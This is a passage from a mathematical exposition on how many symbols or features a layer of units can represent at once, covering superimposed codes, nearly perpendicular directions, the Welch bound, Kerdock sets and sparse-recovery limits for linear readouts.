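Rosenfeld and Touretzky compare these codes with one that avoids overlap. It divides the units into k slots of d/k units, and each slot holds one symbol as a binary number. Under the rule that a symbol is present if all its units are on, plain binary numbers would create ghosts, because 10110 contains all the active units of 10010. The code therefore uses half of each slot for the number and the other half for its complement, in which every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. No such pattern contains another. The number of symbols is

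m = 2^(d/(2k)) = e^(0.347 d/k).

A million symbols need 20 binary digits and so 40 units per slot, which gives 102 slots in a layer of 4,096 units.

| Code | List size, m | Symbols at once (4,096 units, list of a million) | Chance of any ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random receptors | P e^(0.368 d/k) | 81 | 1 percent |
| Random patterns of fixed size | 0.0086 e^(0.468 d/k) | 103 | 1 percent |
| Separate slots | e^(0.347 d/k) | 102 | 0 |

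So separate slots do about as well as overlapping patterns, without any ghosts. A readout that also checks which units are off would not need the complements, and 20 units per slot would give 204 slots. But separate slots make the memory more complicated, because a symbol has a different pattern in each slot. Storing a symbol means finding an empty slot, and checking for it means searching all of them. With overlapping patterns, storing a symbol only means switching on its units, and one later unit with a suitable threshold can detect it.

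### What the exponential relation implies

In all three codes, the list length m grows exponentially with d/k, so for a fixed list and error level, the number of symbols stored at once is proportional to the number of units. The length of the list matters much less. Lengthening it from a million symbols to a billion would reduce the example layer's capacity only from 106 to 77. Reducing the permitted chance of a ghost from 1 percent to one in 100,000 has the same effect, because m and P enter the formula only as the ratio m/P.

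A small increase in k shortens the list drastically. If only 53 symbols need to be present at once, the list could contain about 10¹⁴ symbols. With 152 at once, it could contain only 4,096, the same as a local code. A local code can have all 4,096 on at once, so overlapping patterns are worse than one unit per symbol if more than about 152 symbols must be present together.

The 106 symbols are about a third of the counting limit of 313. At that limit, each stored symbol takes about 13 units, enough to distinguish one set of symbols from another. The readout used here needs more because it tests each symbol separately, and all of the million unstored symbols have to fail. With half the units on, each unit in a pattern halves the chance of a ghost, so reducing that chance to one in 100 million per symbol takes about 27 units. Allowing for overlap between patterns, each stored symbol uses about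 38 units of capacity. The 106 symbols amount to about 1,550 bits, or 0.38 bits per unit. *Improved group testing rates with constant column weight designs* (2016) shows that the same rule can reach 0.693(1 − θ) bits per test when the number of infected people grows as the θ-th power of the population. For the proportions in the example, that is 0.46 bits, but the 1 percent limit on ghosts reduces it.

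Requiring all of a symbol's units to be on also means that the symbol is missed if one of them is wrongly off. Rosenfeld and Touretzky mention that a lower threshold could tolerate some noise. If a symbol counts as present even with one of its units off, the patterns need about 32 units instead of 27, and the capacity of the example layer falls from 106 to about 89.

They also found that, for a list of 2,000 symbols and a 0.1 percent chance of a ghost, a single memory needed 25 to 50 percent fewer units than two memories that each held a random half of the list. The stored symbols seldom divide evenly between the two halves, so each half needs spare capacity. If the number of symbols stored from each half has its own known limit, two separate memories are slightly better.

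### A test on a working system

Touretzky and Hinton, in *Symbols Among the Neurons*, built a production system, which repeatedly applies if-then rules to the contents of a working memory, entirely from on-off units. Its memory stored triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, so there were 15,625 possible triples. Each of its 2,000 units had three random sets of six letters, one for each position, and came on for any of the 216 triples that matched all three. Each triple switched on about 28 units. (As Smolensky showed, this code is a special case of tensor product binding.)

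Rosenfeld and Touretzky stored random triples in this memory until the first ghost appeared, and repeated this 10,000 times. The chance of a ghost reached 1 percent at 48 triples, while the random receptors formula predicted 51. They concluded that building the patterns from letters reduced capacity only slightly.

However, random receptors are a weak standard for this system, because Touretzky and Hinton had adjusted the letter sets so that most patterns contained 26 to 29 units. Fixed-size patterns are a better comparison, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula predicts a capacity of about 65 triples for them. By that standard, the letter structure reduced capacity by about a quarter.

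Some loss is expected because similar triples share many units. The triples FAA and FAB have about six of their 28 units in common, while two unrelated random patterns of that size would share fewer than one on average. Touretzky and Hinton call this effect local blurring. If the memory holds FAA, FAB, FAC and other similar triples, it may be unclear whether FAX is present, though GKQ is clearly absent. The test used random triples, so a memory full of similar ones would probably produce ghosts sooner. The production system usually held about six triples, far below the limit.

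### Guarantees for every set of symbols

A 1 percent chance of a ghost is an average over possible sets of stored symbols, and some sets are certain to produce one. In the example layer, each unit belongs to about 6,600 of the million patterns. For any symbol with 27 units, we can therefore choose 27 other symbols, one for each unit, that together turn on all its units and make it a ghost. So the code holds 106 symbols if they are chosen at random, but fewer than 27 if they are chosen to produce a ghost.

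In 1964, Kautz and Singleton introduced codes without such bad sets. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines a superimposed code as one in which no k patterns together contain another pattern. Kautz and Singleton built theirs from Reed–Solomon codes, which use polynomials to correct errors in data. *Improved bounds for the dimension of divisibility* (2022) describes a version that fits the running example well.

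One code arranges the 4,096 units in a 64 by 64 grid and labels the rows and columns with the elements of a finite field, a number system that here has only 64 numbers. Each symbol is a polynomial of degree at most 3, and its pattern is the polynomial's graph, which has one unit in each column. Any two of these polynomials agree in at most three columns, so 21 stored symbols can cover at most 63 of the 64 units of any other symbol. There are 64⁴ such polynomials, or about 16.8 million, so the code guarantees that any 21 symbols from a list of a million produce no ghosts.

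A much higher guarantee is impossible, because the number of units has to grow roughly as the square of k. The reason is easiest to see when no two patterns share more than one unit. A pattern with k units or fewer needs a unit of its own, or k other symbols could together turn on all its units. If no pattern has its own unit, each has at least k + 1 units and so contains at least k(k + 1)/2 pairs of units. No pair can occur in two patterns, and the layer has only d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so more than d patterns can fit only if d is greater than k² + k + 1.

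*The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) proved nearly the same limit for patterns that overlap in any way, showing that a code with more symbols than units needs at least k² + k + 2 units. *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026) raised this minimum to (k + 1)², which is exact whenever k + 1 is a power of a prime. Since 4,096 is 64², the example layer can guarantee at most 63 symbols if its list is longer than 4,096. It reaches 63 by using the straight lines of the 64 by 64 grid as patterns, but there are only 4,160 lines, which gives it just 64 more symbols than a local code.

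For longer lists, the relevant limit comes from D'yachkov and Rykov (1982), in *Bounds on the Length of Disjunctive Codes*. Дьячков, Воробьев and colleagues (2016), in *Границы скорости дизъюнктивных кодов* ("Bounds on the rate of disjunctive codes"), give it as

(log₂ m)/d ≤ 2 log₂[e(k + 1)/2] / k².

The number of units must therefore be at least about k² log m / (2 log k). With 4,096 units and a million symbols, this limits k to about 50, though that figure is approximate because the formula strictly applies only to very long codes. By the same formula, storing 106 symbols with a guarantee of no ghosts takes at least about 15,600 units, nearly four times as many as storing 106 random symbols with a 1 percent chance of a ghost. The polynomial code would need about 47,500. *Disjoint pairs in set systems and combinatorics of low rank matrices* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2024) describes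 the gap between the best constructions, which need about k² log m units, and the D'yachkov–Rykov limit as an important open problem.

Allowing rare errors removes the square. In *Almost disjunctive list-decoding codes*, D'yachkov, Vorob'ev and colleagues (2015) prove that codes with rare failures have a higher capacity than codes with none. Hunter and colleagues show that if patterns are drawn independently from any probability distribution, the chance that k of them cover another is at least 2^(−d/k−2). Even with the best distribution, the example layer could hold at most 166 symbols with an expected 0.01 ghosts, compared with about 106 for random fixed-size patterns. They also report a surprising result by Alon, Gilboa and Gueron that the largest code with a guarantee is not the best choice for making ghosts rare.

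These limits correct Rosenfeld and Touretzky's estimate of guaranteed capacity. Rosenfeld and Touretzky required any two patterns to share at most (L − 1)/k units, so that k stored symbols can't together cover another symbol's pattern. From a general upper bound on the number of such patterns, they estimated that the number of available symbols, m, is less than e^(0.367 d/k). For 4,096 units and a million available symbols, this would allow a guarantee for up to 108 stored symbols, about as many as random patterns hold with a 1 percent chance of a ghost. The true maximum is below 64, and probably no more than about 50.

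The estimate is too high because it is largest for patterns that use about 37 percent of all units, and hardly any patterns that large can coexist. For k = 100, each would have about 1,507 units. Three would have 4,521, so in a layer of 4,096 units the overlaps between pairs would have to total at least 425. But the rule allows each pair to share only 15 units, or 45 for all three pairs. Rosenfeld and Touretzky built codes with 80 to 90 percent as many symbols as their bound allows, but they warned that they had tested only a small range of cases. Their program took several minutes for a case such as 200 units, k = 5 and an overlap of one unit, and exponentially longer for larger overlaps.

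Their rule of thumb that capacity is proportional to the number of units therefore holds for codes that allow a small chance of error, but not for superimposed codes. In a superimposed code with a fixed list, quadrupling the number of units only roughly doubles the guaranteed number of symbols. Separate slots avoid this limit because a symbol's pattern depends on the slot that holds it. They guarantee 102 symbols in the example layer.

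## How many nearly perpendicular directions are there?

Superposition assigns each feature a direction, but the example layer has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Representing a million features therefore requires nearly perpendicular directions, and the number available depends on how much overlap is acceptable.

As a formula, the coherence of directions a₁, …, a_m of length 1 is

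μ = the largest |a_i · a_j| over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Strohmer and Heath call the coherence μ the maximal frame correlation in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1/2 for the three-colour code, and 1 if two directions coincide or are opposite. At a coherence of 0.1, every two directions are between about 84 and 96 degrees apart. If each linear readout uses the feature's own direction, μ is also the most that one active feature of strength 1 can add to or subtract from another feature's readout.

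### Random directions

The simplest way to find nearly perpendicular directions is to draw them at random. Give each feature a list of d random signs and divide by √d, which makes the length 1. With d = 4,096, every entry is 1/64 or −1/64. The inner product of two such directions is the average of d fair coin flips, scored +1 where the signs agree and −1 where they differ. Its typical size is 1/√d, or 1/64 in the example layer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such averages stray from their expected value, gives

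P(|a_i · a_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2).

A list of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than m²/2. The chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is no greater than the sum of the chances for the separate pairs (the union bound), so it is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this number is 1 or less, at least one possible draw has no bad pair. There are therefore at least

m = e^(dμ²/4)

directions with all inner products below μ.

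For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 13 directions at μ = 0.05, 28,000 at 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2. At μ = 0.1, each pair has at most a 2.6 in a billion chance of failing, and 28,000 directions form about 392 million pairs, so the expected number of failures is at most about one. A single random draw of 2,800 directions would have no failing pairs at least 99 percent of the time. Below μ of about 0.09, the formula gives fewer than 4,096 directions, so it is better to use the 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones. A million directions require a μ of about 0.116.

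The formula understates what is possible because it requires a whole list to succeed in one draw. Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025), a blog post, describes choosing the directions one at a time. After each choice, we shade the parts of the sphere that are too close to the new direction or its opposite, and then choose the next direction from the unshaded part. We can continue at least until the shaded areas add up to the whole sphere. The post's own estimate of the shaded area shrinks with dimension only if the tolerance is above about 33 degrees, but Hoeffding's inequality fills the gap. Each chosen sign list rules out at most a fraction 2e^(−dμ²/2) of all sign lists, so the method finds at least

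½ e^(dμ²/2)

directions. This is half the square of the earlier number, so the 28,000 directions at μ = 0.1 become about 390 million. A million directions now fit at μ = 0.084, and the method overtakes the 4,096 perpendicular directions at about 0.066.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Elhage and colleagues, like many others, cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the claim that a space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The lemma itself is about distances between points. As Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it, any n points can be mapped into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to (log n)/ε², in such a way that every two points x and y satisfy

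(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |f(x) − f(y)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|².

The tolerance ε can be any number between 0 and 1/2. The number of dimensions that the points started in doesn't matter.

To turn this into a result about directions, we apply it to m perpendicular vectors of length 1, e₁, …, e_m, together with the origin. Each vector is at a squared distance of 1 from the origin and 2 from every other vector. We can shift the map so that the origin stays at the origin. The squared length of each f(e_i) is then within ε of 1, and the squared distance between any two is within 2ε of 2. For any two vectors,

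2 f(e_i) · f(e_j) = |f(e_i)|² + |f(e_j)|² − |f(e_i) − f(e_j)|².

The right-hand side would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 without the errors, and the errors change it by at most 4ε. The inner product is therefore at most 2ε in size, or 2ε/(1 − ε) after we rescale the vectors to length 1. The m perpendicular vectors have become m nearly perpendicular ones in far fewer dimensions.

*Simon Says* derives the same conclusion from a bound on the ratio between the old and new cosines, whereas the lemma bounds the difference between them. The ratio bound can't be right, because it would keep perpendicular vectors exactly perpendicular, and m perpendicular vectors don't fit in fewer than m dimensions.

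Going through distances gives a much weaker guarantee than calculating directly. With the constant from Simon Says, the lemma requires more than 8(ln n)/ε² dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and a coherence of 0.2, it guarantees fewer than 70 directions, compared with 6 × 10¹⁷ from the direct calculation. For a million directions, it guarantees only that the coherence is at most 0.39.

Yet the two arguments are nearly the same. According to Larsen and Nelson, all known proofs of the lemma choose the map at random, show that it is very unlikely to distort any one distance, and apply the union bound to all pairs of points. If the map is a matrix of random numbers, it sends e_j to its j-th column, so the nearly perpendicular vectors are random vectors. The direct calculation gives better numbers because it bounds only the inner products.

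### When "exponentially many" applies

The exponent in the random construction is dμ²/4, so the number of directions grows exponentially with d if μ stays fixed. At μ = 0.1, doubling the layer to 8,192 units raises the number from 28,000 to about 784 million. Halving μ reduces the number as much as dividing d by four. If μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the exponent stays constant and the construction gives no more directions in a larger layer.

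Lecture notes from the National Technical University of Athens illustrate the exponential claim with directions that meet at angles between 87 and 93 degrees, which is a coherence of about 0.052. In 4,096 dimensions, drawing all the directions at random at once guarantees only about 17 of them, and choosing them one at a time guarantees about 137. The guarantee for random drawing doesn't exceed the number of dimensions until there are about 14,000 dimensions. It then rises quickly, to a million directions at about 20,000 dimensions and about 200 million at 28,000.

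### The Welch bound

The Welch bound limits coherence from below, for any arrangement of directions. Its proof uses only the rank and the trace of a matrix. Put all the inner products a_i · a_j into a table with m rows and m columns. This matrix has rank at most d, because the directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d of its eigenvalues are not zero. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is m because every direction has length 1. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. If at most d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, so

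m + (sum of (a_i · a_j)² over all i ≠ j) ≥ m²/d.

There are m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest entry can't be smaller than the root of the average square:

μ ≥ √[(m − d) / (d(m − 1))].

For three directions in two dimensions, this gives 1/2, which the three-colour code achieves. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it gives 0.01559, just under 1/64.

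*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extends the proof to readouts that use separate vectors b_i instead of the feature directions a_i. The matrix of products b_i · a_j still has rank at most d, so the same limit holds if each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1. Shrinking b_i reduces the interference but also reduces the signal by the same factor.

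The bound is most restrictive when μ is below 1/√d. Solving it for m gives

m ≤ d(1 − μ²) / (1 − dμ²).

The example layer can have at most 5,461 directions at μ = 1/128, which is half of 1/√d. The limit rises steeply as μ approaches 1/√d, and beyond about that value the bound no longer limits the number of directions.

Strohmer and Heath explain when an arrangement can meet the bound exactly. Every pair of directions must have an inner product of the same size, and the directions must cover the space evenly. Even coverage means that the squares of a vector's inner products with the directions add up to the same multiple of its squared length for every vector. With real numbers, this is possible only if m is at most d(d + 1)/2, and even then not always. For example, five directions in three dimensions would need a coherence of 1/√6, or about 0.408, to meet the bound, but the best arrangement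 has 1/√5, or about 0.447.

Coming close to the bound on average squared interference is much easier. Borobia and colleagues tested seven random codes and found that, with the best linear readout, they were at most 0.05 percent above this bound. However, the worst pair can overlap far more than a typical one. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by about 1/64, but the largest of the 500 billion overlaps would be around 0.11, about seven times as much.

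### Limits for larger overlaps

A more general form of the Welch bound, which Larsen and Nelson quote, also works for μ above 1/√d. Raise every inner product to the k-th power (k is just a whole number in this argument). The results are again inner products, between longer vectors whose entries are products of k entries of the original directions. The longer vectors lie in a space of C(d + k − 1, k) dimensions, so the rank-and-trace argument applies with that number in place of d and μ^k in place of μ:

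μ^(2k) ≥ [m / C(d + k − 1, k) − 1] / (m − 1).

Raising each entry to a power makes small overlaps much smaller but leaves the diagonal entries at 1. With k = 2 and μ = 1/√d, the formula limits m to (d + 1)², or about 16.8 million directions in the example layer.

Alon obtained a limit of the same kind in *Problems and results in extremal combinatorics. I* (2003), from a theorem about matrices that are close to the identity matrix. As *Paper 4 Quiz* (2008), an exercise for a machine learning course, states the theorem, the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times

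log m / (μ² log(1/μ))

when μ lies between 1/√m and 1/2. Random directions need about 2(ln m)/μ² dimensions if we choose them one at a time, so the two results differ by a factor of about log(1/μ). This factor sits in the exponent when we ask for the number of directions, so it makes a vast difference. At μ = 0.05 and d = 4,096, random choice guarantees 84 directions, while the general Welch bound, at its best value of k = 26, allows about 4 × 10⁶⁷.

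Larsen and Nelson removed the logarithmic gap for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma by proving that some sets of n points need a number of dimensions proportional to log(ε²n)/ε², even if the map isn't linear. Jain (2026) proved in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that this many dimensions, with a small correction inside the logarithm, are enough for every set of n points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the central construction in Jain's proof.

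Larsen and Nelson's difficult point sets contain perpendicular vectors together with many scaled sums of them, and the map has to preserve which vectors belong to which sum. Perpendicular vectors alone are easier to map, so these results should not be read as a limit on the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Larsen and Nelson had already noted in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) that, for small ε, the lemma is not optimal for the simplex, the shape whose corners are the tips of perpendicular vectors of equal length.

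### Arrangements that beat random ones

If d is a power of 4, algebra provides d(d + 2)/2 directions with a coherence of exactly 1/√d. Since 4,096 is 4⁶, the example layer has room for

4,096 × 4,098 / 2 = 8,392,704

directions with μ = 1/64. One random draw with the same tolerance guarantees a single direction. In the algebraic arrangement, the worst pair overlaps only as much as a typical random pair.

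*Z4-Kerdock codes, orthogonal spreads, and extremal Euclidean line-sets* (Calderbank, Cameron and colleagues, 1997) traces the arrangement to Cameron and Seidel, who built most of the directions from quadratic formulas. König later added the coordinate axes, which brought the set up to a known upper limit without creating any new angles. Calderbank and colleagues found a uniform description of all the directions.

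In four dimensions, we can check the result by hand. The formula promises 12 directions with inner products of at most 1/2, and these fall into three groups of four:

- The first group contains the four coordinate axes.
- The second contains (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.
- The third contains (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, 1, −1)/2.

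Directions in the same group are perpendicular to each other. An axis has an inner product of ±1/2 with every direction in the other two groups. A direction from the second group has an even number of minus signs and one from the third has an odd number, so their signs agree in either one place or three, and their inner product is also ±1/2.

The version in 4,096 dimensions has 2,049 groups of 4,096 perpendicular directions. One group consists of the coordinate axes, and all the other directions have entries of ±1/64. To build the other groups, the construction labels the 4,096 positions with 12-digit binary numbers and starts from one standard group of perpendicular sign lists. Each further group comes from flipping the signs in these lists at positions given by a quadratic formula in the 12 digits. A Kerdock set is a collection of 2,048 such formulas in which the difference between any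 two is non-singular. This condition ensures that two sign lists from different groups agree in almost exactly half their positions. They agree in 2,080 positions and differ in 2,016, or the other way round (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008, *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations*). These counts differ by 64 out of 4,096 positions, so the inner product of the two directions is ±1/64.

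Abdukhalikov and colleagues also confirm that d(d + 2)/2 is the maximum if every inner product must be 0 or ±1/√d. They knew of sets that reach this maximum only in dimensions that are powers of 4. If the inner products can take any value up to 1/√d, the general Welch bound still limits the number of directions to 16.8 million, about twice as many as in the Kerdock set. A million features use only an eighth of the Kerdock directions, and those directions have a coherence of 1/64, which is 0.2 percent above the Welch bound for a million.

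Other algebraic constructions beat random choice at somewhat larger overlaps. Larsen and Nelson mention sets based on Reed–Solomon codes, and the polynomial code for symbols is one example. Dividing each of its 64-unit patterns by 8 gives a direction of length 1. Polynomials of degree at most t then give 64^(t+1) directions with inner products of at most t/64, so the degree-3 code has a coherence of 0.047.

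| Largest overlap allowed, d = 4,096 | One random draw | Random, one at a time | Algebraic construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64, or about 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 8.4 million (Kerdock) |
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 16.8 million (degree 3) |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 390 million | 4.4 × 10¹² (degree 6) |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²³ (degree 12) |

All these numbers are lower bounds, so the true maximum may be much higher. Choosing random directions one at a time guarantees more directions than the polynomials do once the allowed overlap exceeds about 0.15. Below that, the random formulas give low numbers more because of the method of proof than because the space lacks room.

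Coherence describes only two features at a time, so a list of 8.4 million nearly perpendicular directions doesn't show how many of them can be used together. For example, the Kerdock directions can include the 4,096 coordinate axes and a direction whose entries are all 1/64. Each axis has an inner product of 1/64 with that direction. If 64 of the axis features are active at strength 1, the readout for the feature assigned to that direction is exactly 1, even when that feature is absent.

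## How many features can be active at once and still be read?

When k features are active at once, their small overlaps can add up. If each linear readout uses the feature's own direction, the interference with feature i is

sum over the other active features j of z_j (a_i · a_j),

where every strength z_j is between −1 and 1.

The size of the interference depends on which features are active. Suppose the example layer represents its million features along random directions, and 26 of them are active at strength 1. A typical overlap is 1/64, and overlaps with different signs partly cancel, so the interference with any one inactive feature is typically √26/64, or about 0.08. The largest interference among the million inactive features is about 0.4. The interference can be much larger if the 26 active features are the ones whose directions overlap most with that of one particular inactive feature.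 Their overlaps would all have the same sign and add up to about 1.7, so the inactive feature would appear to be active at a strength above 1.

With an error margin of 0.5, the readout works for a typical set of 26 features but fails for the chosen set. The number of features that can be active at once therefore depends on whether the readout must work for every set or only for almost all of them. It also depends on whether the readout must be linear.

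### Recovering all active features jointly

Interference is an error in the readout, but the activity vector may still contain enough information to correct it. Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. Here the numbers are the m feature strengths, and each unit's activity is one weighted sum of them.

With three colours, the smallest set that produces a given point was easy to find, but with a million features the number of sets to try is enormous. Instead of searching through them, ℓ1 minimisation picks the list of strengths that produces the activity vector and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A computer can find this list efficiently, even when it is long.

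In the three-colour code, the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths doesn't change the activity. Pure red, with strengths (1, 0, 0), therefore produces the same activity as (1 + t, t, t) for any t. The absolute values add up to |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so ℓ1 minimisation correctly returns pure red. Full red with full green produces the same activity as (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If strengths can be negative, the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = −1, so the method wrongly returns blue at strength −1. If they can't be negative, the sum is smallest at t = 0, and the method correctly returns full red with full green.

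In general, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every combination of at most k features if, in every list of strengths that produces no activity (other than the all-zero list), the k largest absolute values add up to less than half the sum of all the absolute values. In the three-colour code, these lists are the nonzero multiples of (1, 1, 1). One entry's absolute value is a third of that sum and two make up two thirds, so the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

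This is hard to check for a large layer, so proofs usually rely on a stronger condition, restricted isometry. It requires the squared length of the activity vector to be within a fraction δ of the sum of the squared strengths, for every combination of at most 2k features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Candès that δ below √2 − 1, about 0.41, is enough.

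Low coherence doesn't guarantee restricted isometry. The Kerdock set has almost the lowest possible coherence, but different groups of its vectors can have the same sum. In four dimensions, the first two axes add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), and so do (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, so no procedure can tell from the sum which pair is active. In 4,096 dimensions, some set of 64 axes has the same sum as a set of 64 sign lists, so the Kerdock set can't distinguish every set of 64 active features.

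Guarantees based on coherence also hold only for small numbers of active features. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2006), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, describe an earlier guarantee that covers at most (1/μ + 1)/4 active features, which is 16 for the Kerdock set. Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound limits any such guarantee to about √d active features, although other conditions on the directions can guarantee more.

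Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, went beyond this limit in 2006. As Garg and colleagues state the result, there are m directions in

d = O(k log(m/k))

dimensions from which ℓ1 minimisation recovers every combination of at most k features exactly. The letter O means "at most a constant times". For a fixed ratio m/k, the number of dimensions is therefore proportional to k.

The constant depends on whether recovery has to work for every set of active features. For a given set and random directions, *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) gives 2k ln(m/k) + 1.25k as the best known explicit number of dimensions that is enough. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, this allows 227 active features, a conservative figure because the formula is a sufficient condition. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that 11.7k[1.5 + ln(m/k)] dimensions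 are enough for every set at once, which guarantees only 29 active features at the same sizes.

In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) treated each set of active features as a face of a many-sided solid and asked which faces survive when the solid is projected into fewer dimensions. The threshold at which a typical face survives differs from the threshold at which all faces survive. In sparse recovery, requiring all faces to survive changes only the constant, and the number of dimensions needed stays proportional to k log(m/k), where k of the m features are active.

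### Why sparse recovery needs the logarithm

If the activity were known exactly, 2k dimensions would be enough to identify k active features. Any 4,096 random directions in the example layer are linearly independent, so two different combinations of at most 2,048 features can't produce the same activity. But finding the right combination could require searching every possible set of features, and a tiny error in the activity could change the answer completely.

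*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that stable recovery needs at least a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions. Stable recovery allows the other m − k strengths to be small instead of exactly zero, and requires the total error of the recovered list to be at most C times the sum of these small strengths.

Their proof compares volumes:

- Choose many sets of k features, each differing from every other in at least k places. There are roughly (m/k)^(k/2) such sets.
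- Around each set, allow all small disturbances whose absolute values add up to at most k/(3 + 2C). Each set then produces a small region of possible activity vectors.
- These regions can't overlap. If they did, the procedure would have to return one list close to two sets that are far apart.
- All the regions have the same shape, and they fit inside a larger copy of it that is 4 + 2C times as wide. In d dimensions the larger copy has (4 + 2C)^d times the volume, so it has room for at most that many regions.

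Taking logarithms gives the bound. Do Ba and colleagues proved, by a different argument, that the bound still holds if the directions are random and the procedure only has to succeed three times in four on each list. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) adds that it holds even with unlimited computing power.

The bound depends on the activity being a weighted sum of feature directions. Do Ba and colleagues point out that a non-linear code could instead store the k largest strengths and their positions in the list, which takes a number of entries proportional to k. According to Vompa, though, a small error in a stored position leads to a completely different feature.

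### A linear readout that works for every set

A unit in the next layer adds up weighted inputs, so it can apply a linear readout but can't solve a minimisation problem in one step. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a fixed linear readout needs to recover each feature to within ε, for every set of at most k active features.

Low coherence is one way to achieve this. The k active features can each contribute at most μ to the interference, so the error stays below ε if all overlaps are below ε/k. Putting this overlap into the formula for random directions gives

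d = 4k² ln(m) / ε².

The k² appears because doubling the number of active features halves the overlap that each may have, which takes four times as many dimensions.

With d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, the formula allows four active features. This requires all overlaps to be below 0.125, and a random draw fails this test at most 1.3 percent of the time. The Kerdock set allows 31 active features, because its overlaps are at most 1/64 and the total interference is therefore at most 31/64, just under the margin of 0.5.

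With the Kerdock set, any 32 features can be active at once and still be read if we shrink every readout vector by 2 percent. The interference with an inactive feature is then at most 0.49, and the error for an active feature is at most 0.495.

No linear readout can guarantee 33 active features in this layer, even if its readout vectors b_i differ from the feature directions. If each b_i is scaled so that b_i · a_i = 1, the 33 largest of the other products b_i · a_j must not make an absent feature seem present, and the 32 largest must not hide a present one. With a margin of 0.5, these conditions force the 33rd-largest product below 1/65, so the squares of the million products for one readout sum to less than 237. But by the rank-and-trace argument behind the Welch bound, the average of these sums over all readouts must be at least 243. The maximum for a million features is therefore exactly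 32.

Longer lists make the limit stricter. Garg and colleagues proved that d must be at least a constant times

(k² / log k) log(m/k),

which is close to the k² log m that random directions need. In the example, the Kerdock set avoids the factor of log m because it has room for 8.4 million features.

To prove this limit, Garg and colleagues assume that d is below it and look for a readout with at least 2k products b_i · a_j larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these products have the same sign, so activating the corresponding features causes more interference than the margin allows. As a first step, they use Alon's theorem about matrices close to the identity to show that any group of m/(4k + 1) features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k.

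The proof needs more than one interfering pair, so it uses a graph in which each feature is a point. A line joins two points if either feature interferes with the other's readout by more than ε/k. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that the graph has so many lines that at least one readout must have 2k large products.

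### Biases and activation functions

A unit in a network usually adds a bias to its weighted sum and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Garg and colleagues showed that adding a bias and activation function doesn't remove the gap between linear readout and sparse recovery. They considered on-off features and required only that each readout be above some threshold when its feature is on and below it when the feature is off. Even then, the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k).

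Enough interfering features can together push an absent feature above its threshold or a present one below it, wherever the threshold lies. A bias can't prevent this because it only moves the threshold. An increasing activation function can't either, because it keeps the readout's values in the same order. If a threshold separates "on" from "off" after the function is applied, some threshold on the original weighted sum would have separated them too.

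Shi and colleagues' nonlinear readout of two features from one dimension is no exception, because it doesn't work for every set of two.

### A linear readout that works for almost every set

The sets that force d to grow as k² are rare. Vompa derived the number of dimensions needed if the readout only has to work with high probability for a given set of active features. The result assumes that

- the feature directions are independent and uniformly random,
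- the strengths are at most 1 in size, and
- the strengths don't depend on the directions.

The strengths may otherwise have any distribution, and they may depend on one another.

Take one feature i and hold its direction and all the strengths fixed. Its overlap with each active direction is random, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The interference is a sum of at most k such overlaps, each multiplied by a strength of at most 1, so its variance is at most k/d. Vompa shows that the average of e^(λU), for an overlap U and any number λ, is at most e^(λ²/(2d)), as it would be for a normal distribution with the same variance. Multiplying the bounds for k independent overlaps and choosing the best λ gives

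P(|interference| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/(2k)).

The union bound over all m features multiplies this by m. To keep the total chance of failure below a chosen level, which we can call q, it is enough that

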